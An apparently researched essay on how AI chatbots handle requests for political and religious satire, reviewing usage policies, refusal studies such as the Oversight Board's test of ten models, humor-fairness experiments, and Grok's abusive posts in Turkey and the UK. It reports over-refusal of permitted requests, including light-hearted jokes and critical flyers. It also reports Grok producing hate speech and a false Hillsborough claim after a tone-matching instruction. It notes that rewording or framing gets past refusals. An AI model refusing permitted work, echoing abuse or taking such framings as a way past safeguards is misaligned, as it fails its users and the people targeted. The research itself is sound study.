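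Google's rules allow exceptions for artistic work and for content whose public benefits outweigh its harms. The Future of Free Speech thought this too vague to be very useful, because Google doesn't explain how it decides. SpaceXSI's policy doesn't mention satire. The company promises to maximise users' control, but forbids depicting a person "in a defamatory manner or portraying them in a false light". Taken literally, that would cover the Falwell advertisement. The company probably doesn't intend this, but a user can't tell from the text.

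Rules on political content have become more permissive. Anthropic used to ban all lobbying and campaign content, but in September 2025 it replaced the ban with narrower rules against deception and election interference. A model trained under the old rule may still respond cautiously to a request for a protest leaflet. The current policy prohibits false information about candidates and invented statements that appear to come from them. It also forbids customers from using Claude to identify material for a government to censor. Google's rules also bar deceptive claims about democratic processes, and SpaceXSI has no specific rule on political content.

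Anthropic's constitution compares Claude's role to that of a judge or civil servant who serves people with opposing politics. By default, Claude should keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself, though it should be willing to argue for positions it doesn't hold. Writing a satirical poem at a user's request falls under that willingness to argue. But satire is always one-sided, so a model could easily learn to treat a request for a biased poem as a request for its own opinion.

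Religion gets less attention. Anthropic bars customers from promoting discrimination based on religion, among other characteristics. Like OpenAI's rule, this protects people rather than doctrines. Google bans hate speech without naming specific groups, and SpaceXSI does not mention religion. None of the three usage policies has a rule about blasphemy, so a model that refuses every joke about a prophet goes beyond them.

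OpenAI and Anthropic accept fiction as a reason for some content but not all. Under OpenAI's rules, a creative setting can justify gore but not working directions for a weapon. Under Anthropic's constitution, when a user wants a realistic portrayal of a crime, Claude should weigh the value of the creative work against the chance that someone will misuse the details. Neither company allows sexual content involving children, even in fiction.

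These documents mostly support the view that a model has not been jailbroken when it mocks a president. Anthropic and SpaceXSI both prohibit jailbreaking, but Anthropic's example is telling a model to produce harmful output, which would not cover a harmless limerick. Anthropic also tells customers that being blocked by its safeguards does not in itself mean they have broken the rules. It therefore accepts that some blocked requests are legitimate, which is an important part of the free-expression argument.

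Local law is an exception. Anthropic tells customers to obey the laws of their jurisdiction, and SpaceXSI forbids its customers even to attempt to generate content that is illegal in theirs. Insulting the king is a crime in Thailand, so a limerick about him could put a Thai user in breach of either policy. If the developer also meant its model to enforce that law, the model hasn't misunderstood its developer by refusing, and the free-expression objection applies to the developer's rule.

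### "Only joking" as a cover for hate

The most serious objection to this view is that propagandists also use jokes. In *Humour and Hatred* (2001), the social psychologist Michael Billig studied three websites that published racist jokes and sympathised with the Ku Klux Klan. The sites carried disclaimers that the jokes were only jokes, but Billig found that the surrounding text undermined these disclaimers by encouraging readers to enjoy imagining violence against black people.

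Some extremists have made this ambiguity a policy. In 2017 HuffPost published a style guide for contributors to the *Daily Stormer*, an American neo-Nazi website. It said outsiders should not be able to tell whether the site was joking. *Media Manipulation and Disinformation Online* (Marwick and Lewis, 2017) describes how people on the far right used irony to spread racist ideas while denying that they believed them. A Soviet worker who told a joke about Stalin could also deny meaning it. Deniability protects anyone who fears the consequences of speaking plainly, including people whose views others have good reason to object to.

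Some evidence also suggests that a joke can do harm that a plain statement doesn't. Ford, Boxer and colleagues (2008), in *More Than "Just a Joke"*, had men read sexist jokes, sexist statements without humour, or neutral jokes, then asked how much they would give to a women's organisation. Men who already held hostile views of women offered less after the sexist jokes than after either alternative. The researchers think humour signals that nobody present will take prejudice seriously, so prejudiced people feel freer to act on it.

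This was a small laboratory study of men who were already prejudiced, so it doesn't show that jokes make unprejudiced people prejudiced. But it is evidence against the assumption that an insult is always milder as a joke. Language models add to the worry because a propagandist can ask for hundreds of jokes in an afternoon and call them all satire.

Defenders of satire reply that a model can judge a joke by its content and target, whatever its genre. A limerick accusing a minister of theft and a limerick accusing Jews of poisoning wells have the same form, but a model can write the first and refuse the second. On this view, calling something a joke should neither excuse it nor count against it. OpenAI's ban on demeaning people for their religion already works this way.

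Courts make such judgments too. In 2008 the French comedian Dieudonné M'Bala M'Bala brought Robert Faurisson, a convicted Holocaust denier, on stage to receive a prize from an actor dressed as a concentration camp prisoner. French courts fined Dieudonné for racial insult. He appealed to the European Court of Human Rights, which had protected Eon's placard, but in 2015 it refused to hear the case in full. It thought the show had become something like a political rally and that the comic setting did not change what the performance communicated.

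However, a reader often has to recognise that a text is satire before they can work out its target. In *A Modest Proposal* (1729), Jonathan Swift recommends that the Irish poor sell their babies as food. Someone who ignored the irony would think Swift was attacking the poor, when he was attacking the people who exploited them. A model that judged only the literal content would refuse to write anything similar.

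People who know something is satire can still disagree about its target. The American sitcom *All in the Family* ridiculed its bigoted main character, Archie Bunker. Vidmar and Rokeach (1974), in *Archie Bunker's Bigotry*, found that prejudiced viewers were more likely than others to admire him and to think he won the arguments. A model asked for a comic bigot's monologue can make the bigot the target and still give some readers a speech they agree with.

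A court also has much more information than a model. The UN's Rabat Plan of Action, which offers guidance on when hate speech should be a crime, lists six things to consider: the social context, the speaker's position, the speaker's intent, the content and form, how widely the speech spreads, and how likely it is to cause harm. A model can assess the content and form of its own reply. It usually has only the user's account of the rest, and it can't determine whether a joke will end up in a comedy club or on a neo-Nazi website.

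Uncertainty about where a joke will appear matters much less for jokes about rulers than for jokes about minorities. A limerick about a president's corruption is legitimate in nearly any setting. A joke about immigrants may be affectionate when an immigrant comedian tells it and threatening when someone posts it outside a migrant hostel. Caution is easier to defend for jokes about minorities, although it also produced the refusal that the comedian in Mirowski and colleagues' workshops complained about.

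## Political content: what models do when asked to satirise governments and leaders

The best evidence on whether models will mock a real government comes from the Oversight Board. In March 2026, the Board sent seven different requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two asked for criticism, in the form of the protest flyer and the satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two concerned violence. The Board made each request about ten places and, within each place, about four targets: a named leader, a high office, an institution or ruling party, and the government in general. With five repetitions, the full design comes to

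7 requests × 10 places × 4 targets × 10 models × 5 repetitions = 14,000 replies.

Technical failures reduced this to 13,524.

The Board calls Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey restrictive because they have laws against criticising the authorities and actively enforce them. It calls Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States permissive because they have no such laws or rarely use them. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom worldwide, classes all the restrictive places as "not free" and all the permissive ones as "free". The Board tested no "partly free" places, so its results may not apply to countries such as India.

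Human reviewers sorted 1,090 replies into refusals and answers, and the Board used their labels to build an automatic classifier for each request. On 390 new replies, the classifiers agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time, mistaking five refusals for answers and five answers for refusals. These errors can't explain the larger differences. The Board also gave every model a standing instruction to follow the user's instructions exactly, which may have made refusals rarer.

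### Which governments the models would criticise

On average, models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about permissive governments and 34% of those about restrictive ones. The table gives both rates for eight of the models, with flyers and limericks combined.

| Model | Permissive governments | Restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
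| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board uses "Claude Sonnet 4" as shorthand for version 4.5. The remaining two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, must together have refused about two thirds of the requests about restrictive governments for the average to reach 34%.

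GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast treated the two groups of governments alike, so the overall gap comes from the other models. Both Gemini models belong to the same generation of Google's models, but one refused 30% of requests about restrictive governments and the other refused none. That difference is hard to reconcile with a company-wide policy of protecting such governments.

The Board also ran a statistical analysis that allowed for differences between models, places and targets. In this analysis, the odds of refusal (the probability of a refusal divided by the probability of an answer) were about 8.6 times as high for restrictive governments, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.1. The averages alone give a ratio of only about 3.2, partly because they mix models that never refuse with models that often do. The interval is wide largely because the Board had only ten places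 to compare, however many replies it collected about each.

Results sometimes varied widely between leaders. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III. It wrote none about Xi Jinping, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman or the king of Thailand, and one of five about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer about Erdoğan, although Turkey is one of the restrictive countries.

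Models refused 45% of requests about China, according to Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, an article about the Board's findings. Taiwan had the fifth-highest rate of the ten places, above at least one of the restrictive countries, although people there can criticise their government freely. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other permissive places. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 47.5% and 7.5%. Taiwan's own laws can't explain this, but its dispute with China might, if the models learned to treat anything close to that dispute as delicate. (The Board's table of refusals about Taiwan seems to list several other models under the wrong names. It gives Gemini 3 Flash a rate of 25%, for example, although the Board's text describes that model as refusing nothing.)

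The Board could not establish why the models behaved this way. It suspects that some differences come from weak associations in the training text and that the more consistent ones come from later training. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, describes a separate study, published in *Nature*, that supports the first explanation. Its researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English, ChatGPT replied that people don't generally consider it one, but in Chinese it said that this depends on how you define democracy. Text that a government has influenced may affect a model's answers even if the government never contacts the developer.

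By contrast, models refused the same share of opinion requests, 41%, for both groups of governments. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting a permissive government, but also more likely to advise against protesting a restrictive one. The advice against protest may reflect the danger to protesters rather than support for the government. Of the 232 replies that advised against protest in a restrictive country, 133 came with reasoning that mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive countries. If the danger to protesters affects a model's advice, it may also affect whether the model will write a flyer for them.

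### Why the limericks don't settle the question

Nearly all the models refused limericks less often than flyers, for both groups of governments. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, which refused neither, and DeepSeek-R1, which refused limericks slightly more often than flyers when the government was permissive.

The Board's text gives no figure for the gap between flyers and limericks, but its examples suggest that it was large for some models. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each refused 16 of the 25 flyers (64%) about named leaders of restrictive countries, and 30% of all the flyers and limericks about restrictive governments. The Board sent equal numbers of requests for each, so a model that refused 64% of all the flyers and no limericks would have a combined refusal rate of 32%. These two models therefore refused hardly any limericks, unless they were much more willing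 to write flyers about institutions than about named leaders.

Only the flyer request mentions a protest, so models may have refused it more often than the limerick for that reason, and not because the limerick was humorous. To separate the two explanations, the Board would also have needed to request a serious critical article unrelated to a protest, and a comic flyer for use at one. If models wrote the article as readily as the limerick, and refused the comic flyer as often as the serious one, the protest would explain the whole gap.

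The reasons in models' refusals often concerned the protest. Claude Opus 4's refusals mentioned that people could use the material in political protests, Gemini 3 Pro's mentioned the dangers of political activism, and DeepSeek-R1's mentioned the risk of inciting discord in China. Such explanations are unreliable, and one fits the results badly. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia nearly always mentioned laws against insulting the monarch. Those laws apply to a mocking limerick at least as clearly as to a protest flyer, so a model following them should have refused both.

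The scoring also favoured the limericks, because a limerick counted as an answer if it contained a single unflattering reference to its target. This requires much less of a model than writing a page of complaints for a crowd to hand out.

### How much a protest can matter

King, Pan and Roberts found that Chinese censors cared more about whether a post might help people organise than about whether it criticised the government. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models make the same distinction, using four American models, four Chinese ones and two small models that anyone can download.

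In each request, an ordinary citizen asks for help with something lawful and peaceful. Liu and colleagues varied three features. The citizen either wants to organise other people, for example in a strike or petition, or wants to research and write something alone. The citizen either supports or opposes a government policy. And the policy belongs to China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Across 18 policies, these combinations produced

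2 × 2 × 3 × 18 = 216 requests.

Within each set, the Chinese, foreign and invented versions differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The organising and solo requests were the same length. Liu and colleagues added 12 requests with no political content, such as organising a blood-donation drive or writing a guide to one.

The table shows how many percentage points refusals rose when the citizen wanted to organise others instead of writing alone.

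| | All political requests | Supporting the government | Opposing the government | No political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 27.1 | 30 | 24 | 8 |
| American models | 14.5 | 7 | 22 | 0 |

For Chinese models, the refusal rate rose from 32.6% to 59.7%. It was on average only 15 percentage points higher for requests that opposed the government than for requests that supported it. These models refused more than half of the requests to organise in support of the government, so suppression of dissent can't be the only reason for the refusals. The effect was smaller for community events, so organising in general explains only part of the increase.

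A critical flyer and a satirical limerick both oppose their target, so the most relevant figures are the 24 and 22 points for requests that oppose the government. An effect that large could explain much of the difference between the flyers and limericks, and perhaps all of it for some models, even if humour had no effect. But the flyer request may have raised refusals by less, because making a flyer for a protest that is already happening is a smaller contribution than recruiting people for a strike in two cities.

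The American models refused only 0.5% of the solo requests, although these were entirely serious and half of them opposed a government. A user writing serious criticism alone would therefore rarely need a joke to get past a refusal. This may be less true of attacks on named leaders, since Liu and colleagues asked for evidence-based briefs about policies, which are gentler than satire.

### China and everywhere else

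Changing the country had the largest effect on the Chinese models. They refused 86.1% of requests about China, 24.0% of the same requests about foreign democracies and 28.5% of those about invented places. After adjusting for the other features, Liu and colleagues put the gap between China and foreign countries at 62 percentage points. Kimi, one of these models, gave a citizen a detailed plan for organising a petition in Canada. When the cities were Chinese, it declined to help with the same petition and suggested official channels instead.

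American models refused 22.9% of requests about China, none about foreign democracies and 0.3% about invented places. Because they almost never refused a solo request, nearly all of their refusals must have been of requests about organising in China, roughly 45% of which they refused. This agrees with the Board's finding that American models are also more reluctant to help people criticise restrictive governments. But every foreign country in the experiment other than China was a democracy, so the results can't show whether American models treat China as a special case or would respond the same way to requests about Saudi Arabia.

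These comparisons within each model are stronger evidence than a comparison between countries of origin. Liu and colleagues found that, relative to other harmful requests, Chinese models were 18.4 percentage points less likely than the other models to help with political ones. But about a quarter of the 70 ways to split the eight models into two groups of four would give a difference at least that large, and leaving out two of the American models removed the difference.

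The Chinese models were also stricter than the censors in King and colleagues' studies. They refused 42% of requests to write criticism alone, which those censors mostly left up, even though three of the four models could usually tell criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify requests instead of carrying them out, those three correctly labelled such criticism as unlikely to mobilise anyone 95.2% of the time. The fourth, Doubao, sometimes refused even to classify requests, but only when they involved political organising in China.

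Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment in Chinese. The effect of organising was almost the same, at 29.2 points, but the models deflected in 23% of replies to political requests, compared with 2% in English. A study that counted only refusals would therefore make the models look more helpful in Chinese than they were. The Board asked all its questions in English, so its figures may not apply to users in Beijing or Taipei.

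Liu and colleagues also found that rewording a refused request often worked, and that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around.

### Violent satire

The Board's two requests about violence allow another comparison between serious and comic writing. One is for a reasoned argument that violence against a leader or institution is justified, and the other is for a satirical limerick that depicts or endorses such violence. Neither mentions a protest, so this comparison avoids the main problem with the flyers.

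Models refused between 92% and 94% of these requests for each group of governments. The two Claude models, the two DeepSeek models and the two OpenAI models all refused more than 97%, Gemini 3 Pro refused 96%, and Llama 4 Maverick refused 91%. Only Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash answered often enough for a useful comparison of whether humour makes a difference.

Grok 4 Fast wrote the violent satire 35% of the time and the serious justification 18% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the justification 46% of the time. Its rate for satire follows from its overall refusal rate of 72%, which means that it answered 28% of the two kinds of request combined. Since the Board sent equal numbers of each,

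(46% + satire rate) ÷ 2 = 28%,

which gives a satire rate of about 10%.

Grok 4 Fast was about twice as likely to write the comic version as the serious one, while Gemini 3 Flash was more than four times as likely to write the serious one. Each model received about 200 requests of each kind, so these differences are probably not due to chance, though repeating one request five times provides less information than making five different requests. If joking generally got past refusals, both models should have been more likely to write the satire.

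A limerick counted as an answer if it referred to violence even in an oblique or cartoonish way, so hitting a president with a frying pan would have been enough. This low standard should have raised the satire rate for both models. It may partly explain why Grok 4 Fast answered the satirical version more often than the serious one, but it makes Gemini 3 Flash's opposite result more surprising.

One possible explanation is that serious arguments for political violence have a respectable history. Gemini 3 Flash's justifications referred to the right to revolution, social contract theory, just war theory and tyrannicide, all standard subjects in courses on political thought. A limerick about attacking a president has no such academic setting. The model refused none of the ordinary limericks, so satirical verse alone did not trigger refusals. If this explanation is right, an academic framing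 worked better than a comic one for this model, at least on this subject.

Grok 4 Fast was the only model whose refusals in this part of the study clearly depended on which government the request was about. It refused 89% of violent requests about restrictive governments and 61% of those about permissive ones, although it had written every ordinary flyer and limerick about both. A model that shows no bias when users ask for mild criticism may still show it when they ask for something more extreme.

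### Jokes about the left and the right

Americans often worry less about how a chatbot treats foreign rulers than about whether it will mock one of their own parties and protect the other. In an early example from February 2023, *Forbes* reported a claim that ChatGPT had refused to write a poem about Donald Trump but had written one about Joe Biden. Brookings' *The politics of AI* confirmed this in mid-April, but a second check in early May found that ChatGPT was willing to write the poem about Trump too.

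The user in this example asked for a poem, not a joke. A model that declines to write a poem about a politician may be avoiding praise, and might readily mock the same person. We therefore can't infer from the refusal which of the two men ChatGPT would have been more willing to satirise.

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that models wrote more positively about left-of-centre public figures than about right-of-centre ones. The models also used more phrases typical of Democrats' speeches in the US Congress than of Republicans' speeches. This second result may not be political, according to the study, because Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "fiscal year". If models do write more warmly about politicians on the left, their jokes about them may also be gentler, but the study tested neither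 jokes nor refusals.

The Board's results are little help in detecting party preference, because the Board asked only about people and institutions in power and never compared a leader with a domestic opponent. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers requested about Trump, four of five about Gabriel Boric, then the left-wing president of Chile, and three of five about Shigeru Ishiba, then the conservative prime minister of Japan. These results show no obvious party preference, but the samples are tiny and the three countries are very different.

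No published study seems to have tested systematically whether models treat jokes about one party's politicians differently from jokes about another's. Researchers could test this by sending the same request many times and changing only the politician's name, using pairs of opponents who are about equally famous and hold similar offices. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) uses a similar method, but it swaps the social identities of a joke's teller and target instead of politicians' names. It also distinguishes flat rejections from replies in which the model gently offers a substitute joke. A test on politicians would need to do the same and also score how harsh the jokes were, because a model that agreed to every request could still write savage jokes about one senator and affectionate ones about another.

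### Testing the joke by itself

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of comic framing on how models respond to political requests, for example by asking for the same criticism of the same leader once seriously and once as a joke. Cisneros-Velarde made this kind of comparison with harmful requests, but few of them concerned politics.

In the closest political test, Yadav and colleagues examined whether a hypothetical scenario changed how seven models responded to sensitive political requests. They had built a collection of 3,600 requests, half of them from tweets that Twitter had removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. The other half came from a list of subjects sensitive in China, which a language model had adapted to other countries. For example, a question about one government's treatment of a region might become a question about another government's.

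Yadav and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios did not reliably reduce refusals, and in some cases increased them. The scenarios involved ethical dilemmas, which may have made the models more cautious. They weren't funny, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, are now old, so a joke might work differently on a current model. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an indirect approach to a political subject will work better than a plain question.

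There is little evidence about newer models. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are among the most recent models with published refusal rates for political requests, but none of those requests was comic. The Board's figures for satire come from models that were already available in March 2026. Such figures can go out of date quickly. For example, the refusal to write a poem about Trump disappeared within about three weeks of Brookings confirming it.

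## Religious content: jokes about faiths, founders and believers

A religious joke may mock a doctrine (such as reincarnation), a revered figure (such as Muhammad) or the religion's followers. A model may treat these targets differently, since developers' rules mostly protect people. The best data are on jokes about believers. Most of the evidence on jokes about founders comes from a few days of posts by Grok, xAI's chatbot, and there is even less on jokes about doctrines.

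### Jokes about believers

*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* measured how often five models refused to write jokes about different groups of people. Each request named a speaker and a target, for example a Christian joking about a Muslim, and the researchers then swapped the two. They used 33 identities in ten categories, such as race, wealth and religion. The religious identities were Jewish, Christian, Muslim, Hindu and atheist. Speakers joked only about targets from the same category, including their own group, which gave 121 pairs. The researchers put every pair into 80 versions of the request, for a total of

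121 pairs × 80 versions × 5 models = 48,400 requests.

Religion supplied 25 of the pairs, and so 10,000 of the requests.

On average, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 73% of requests for a Christian's joke about a Muslim and 60% of requests for a Muslim's joke about a Christian. These averages exclude the fifth model, Grok 4. The researchers found similar gaps in other categories. They think models have learned a ranking of social groups, which makes them stricter with jokes that "punch down" at people with less power.

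Both rates are high partly because half of the 80 versions asked for something openly hostile, such as a joke that belittles the target. The other half asked for something light-hearted. A model that refused every hostile joke and wrote every light-hearted one would have a refusal rate of 50%. Rates of 73% for jokes by Christians about Muslims and 60% for jokes by Muslims about Christians therefore mean that the four models refused at least 46% and 20% of the light-hearted versions, respectively. Most people would call that over-refusal, although the researchers point out that someone could still misuse a joke requested in friendly terms.

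The study counted any reply without the requested joke as a refusal. This included deflections, such as a kind joke in place of a cruel one, and substitutes that the model offered openly. For example, when asked for a Hindu's joke about how stupid atheists are, a model objected to stereotypes and then offered a joke in which a Hindu and an atheist become best friends over a meal. GPT-4o did the classification, and its labels matched a human reviewer's on 97% of 1,540 replies, so the totals are probably reliable.

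Among the religious pairs, the largest gap was between Jews and atheists. All five models refused an atheist's joke about a Jew more often than a Jew's joke about an atheist, but by very different amounts.

| Model | Extra refusals when the atheist tells the joke (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8.8 |
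| Grok 4 | 3.8 |

Each model received 80 requests in each direction. Claude refused 25 more of the atheist's jokes, and Grok refused three more. Only the results for Claude and DeepSeek were statistically significant. Religion also mattered less than some other differences between people. Claude's gap was 67.5 points for jokes between rich and poor.

A ranking by power doesn't explain the Jewish and atheist gap very well. Atheists are not an obviously dominant group, and some countries punish them by law. If models avoided jokes about the less powerful group, we might also expect them to avoid Christians' jokes about atheists more than the reverse, but the two directions differed by only 3.5 points on average. A simpler explanation is that models have learned that jokes about Jews are often antisemitic, so they avoid them whoever the teller is.

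The supposed teller did matter when he belonged to the group he was joking about. The researchers measured this with

speaker effect = refusal rate with the speaker named − refusal rate with no speaker named.

Claude was less strict when the person telling the joke belonged to the religious group it was about. This speaker effect was −40 points for Hindus and between −29 and −36 for the other four religious groups. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini were also more lenient with insiders, while Grok 4, which was less strict to begin with, was clearly more lenient only with Jews. People often judge jokes this way too, and this leniency would help a Muslim comedian who wants material about growing up Muslim. But the model has to rely on the user's word about who will tell the joke.

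Naming a speaker from a different religion had much less effect. Of 100 comparisons (20 such pairs across five models), five were statistically significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. However, four of the five were for Claude, which refused more often in all four. Its refusals of jokes about Christians rose by 15 points both when the speaker was Muslim and when he was Hindu. If this effect is real, Claude was more likely to refuse jokes between faiths in either direction, which again fits poorly with the idea that models let weaker groups mock stronger ones.

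Every request in the study was for a joke, so these results don't show whether joking makes a refusal more or less likely. Testing that would require serious requests with the same speaker and target, such as a request for a Christian's critical paragraph about Muslims. If the four models had refused 90% of those requests, a 73% refusal rate for the jokes would suggest that comic framing reduced refusals, whereas if they had refused 40%, it would suggest that comic framing increased them. The models are also old. The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku from October 2024.

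The study also provides little evidence about jokes on doctrines or founders. Some requests were for jokes about the target's customs, which for a religious person might include fasting or prayer, but the butt of the joke was always a person.

### Serious arguments against religions

SpeechMap, a public project by the pseudonymous developer xlr8harder, tests how models respond to requests for contentious writing. It provides a rough baseline for comparing joke requests with serious ones. Some of its requests ask models to argue for outlawing particular religions, and AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All* reports how often the models complied.

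| Religion or practice to outlaw | Models' compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Judaism | 10.5% |
| Hinduism | 16.1% |
| Islam | 18.5% |
| Christianity | 27.4% |
| Buddhism | 37.1% |
| Satanism | 51.6% |
| Witchcraft | 68.5% |

An argument for outlawing Islam is closer to hostility to believers than to criticism of Islamic doctrine, because it proposes to take away the freedom of the people who practise the religion. It's also more threatening than most jokes, and a model that refuses to make it might still give reasons to doubt a particular belief.

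The figures cover 34 models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, so they too are out of date. All seven percentages are consistent with a total of 124 replies for each religion. If that was the sample size, models made the case against Hinduism 20 times and against Islam 23 times. The larger difference between Judaism (13) and Christianity (34) is more likely to be real.

AIM Research describes the models as far more willing to argue against minority or stigmatised beliefs. That fits Satanism and witchcraft but not Judaism, a small minority religion that was the most protected. Models may be most careful about groups whose persecution features heavily in their training text. They may also not classify witchcraft as a religion, or arguing against witchcraft may be easy because so many governments have banned it.

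As in the joke study, models were more protective of Muslims than of Christians. The gap was about nine points for the serious arguments and 13 for the jokes. Models were also protective of Jews in both projects. The unequal treatment of religions is therefore probably not specific to humour. The levels of protection can't be compared, because the projects used different models and scoring, and asking for an argument for a ban is much more extreme than asking for a light-hearted joke.

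SpeechMap's own data may allow a better comparison. According to AIM Research, its collection of nearly 500 themes includes both satire and criticism of religion. Neither AIM Research's article nor SpeechMap's newsletter gives a separate score for satire, but the project publishes its requests and replies, so a researcher should be able to pick out the satirical requests. Those requests would properly test comic framing only if each had a serious counterpart with the same target.

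Such a comparison would also have to account for how the choice of judge affects the scores. SpeechMap uses a language model to sort replies into full compliance, evasion and refusal, and it recently replaced GPT-4o with Grok 4.1 Fast. Across 569,000 replies from 269 models, the overall compliance rate barely changed, from 63.8% to 63.6%. But about 5% of individual judgements changed, many of them on evasive replies, and the score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 34.9% to 29.0%. That drop of nearly six points is about two thirds of the gap between Islam and Christianity. Satire would probably be even harder to judge, because a gentle joke about a religion can be a successful reply or an evasion, depending on what the user wanted.

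### Insults to Muhammad, Atatürk and Erdoğan

Grok, unlike most chatbots, replies to people in public on the social network X. In July 2025 its replies caused trouble in Turkey. Bianet, a Turkish news site, reports that after an update on 6 July, users began asking Grok for profanity about politicians and other public figures. Grok responded with obscene messages about President Erdoğan and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. Some of the messages also targeted their mothers and wives.

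On 9 July a court in Ankara ordered restrictions on Grok at the request of the city's chief prosecutor, whose statement, as Bianet quotes it, complained of offensive remarks about "Atatürk, our President, and our Prophet". Bianet described the order as a ban on the whole chatbot, but Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) says the court blocked only some of its posts. The legal scholar Yaman Akdeniz put the number at about 50, and Turks could still use Grok afterwards.

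The prosecutor's list groups a serving politician, a national hero and the founder of a religion. The published accounts describe the insults to the two politicians in some detail, but not what Grok wrote about Muhammad. It could have been a joke, a crude insult or a claim about his life, and a court in another country might have treated these quite differently. In Turkey, the phrase "religious values" can also cover a good deal of political speech. The same month, a deputy minister accused Spotify of hosting material that insulted "the beliefs of our society". According to FIRE, this apparently included a playlist that mocked Erdoğan's wife for her spending.

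Comic framing probably didn't get past a guardrail here. In Bianet's account, people asked for profanity almost directly and got it. Some of them probably found the results funny, but that doesn't make the request a joke. The update had also reportedly loosened Grok's filters and included an instruction to accept politically incorrect content that Grok could support with arguments.

There was a second change that week. xAI later apologised for antisemitic posts that Grok had made on 8 July and blamed them on old instructions that had been put back into the system. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that these instructions told Grok not to worry about offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI found that the instruction about tone made Grok go along with unsavoury posts when it should have refused. The instructions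 took effect at about 9 a.m. Turkish time on 8 July and lasted 16 hours, so they may have contributed to the insults in Turkey, though xAI's explanation doesn't mention the country. They can't account for anything Grok posted on 6 or 7 July.

If a developer instructed a model to match the user's tone, any comic or abusive framing would have a stronger effect. The model would answer solemnly if the question were solemn and obscenely if it were obscene. This effect would come from the developer's instruction, and the developer could stop it by deleting that sentence. It can be explained without the theory of mismatched generalisation, in which safety training failed to cover joking requests.

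xAI did not stand by everything Grok had written. That week Grok's account on X said that the company was removing "inappropriate" posts and had taken steps to stop hate speech before Grok published it. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said of the posts praising Hitler that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", as Dawn's *Grok under fire for posts praising Hitler, insulting Islam* (2025) reports. So xAI may well have meant its model to refuse some of what the Turkish users requested. If it did, they got past the company's intentions, but the company had already taken down most of what stood in their way.

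### Vulgar comments about Islam and Hinduism

In March 2026, X users got Grok to produce abuse by asking it for "vulgar" comments and telling it to hold nothing back. Harris (2026) reported in the Sky News article *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* that the replies included profanities about Islam and Hinduism, "disparaging the religions with racist vitriol". Other replies mocked fatal football disasters, and one falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 97 deaths at Hillsborough.

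Harris's description suggests that the posts attacked both the two religions and their followers, since racism is directed at people. The distinction matters for judging them. A coarse joke about the number of Hindu gods mocks a doctrine, and many defenders of free expression would protect it. OpenAI's rules, for example, would forbid abuse of Indians that uses Hinduism as an excuse, whatever form it took. Harris doesn't quote the religious posts, so we can't tell how many were of each kind.

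The British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". It pointed out that chatbots that let users share content come under the Online Safety Act, which requires services to prevent illegal material, including hatred. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue under the Act. The day before Sky News published its report, Musk responded that "only Grok speaks the truth". X deleted the posts that Sky had flagged. Particle.news' *X Investigates Grok After Offensive Posts on Hillsborough and Munich* says that X's head of government affairs told members of parliament that engineers were looking for a way to prevent more of them.

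Journalists disagreed about whether the users had bypassed any safeguards. TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts about religion* described a particular style of request that could push Grok into such replies, which sounds like a jailbreak. Social Media Today attributed the posts to Grok's "unhinged mode", a feature that lets users ask for vulgar roasts of any person or group. If that is right, the users were using the product as its maker intended.

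Some evidence points to a guardrail. Harris noticed that Grok did not answer some requests for vulgar comments, and thought xAI might have programmed it to ignore certain terms. If so, the word "vulgar" made Grok less likely to answer, whereas a successful comic framing should make it more likely to. The deletions are weaker evidence of a guardrail, because a company can permit something until it becomes embarrassing.

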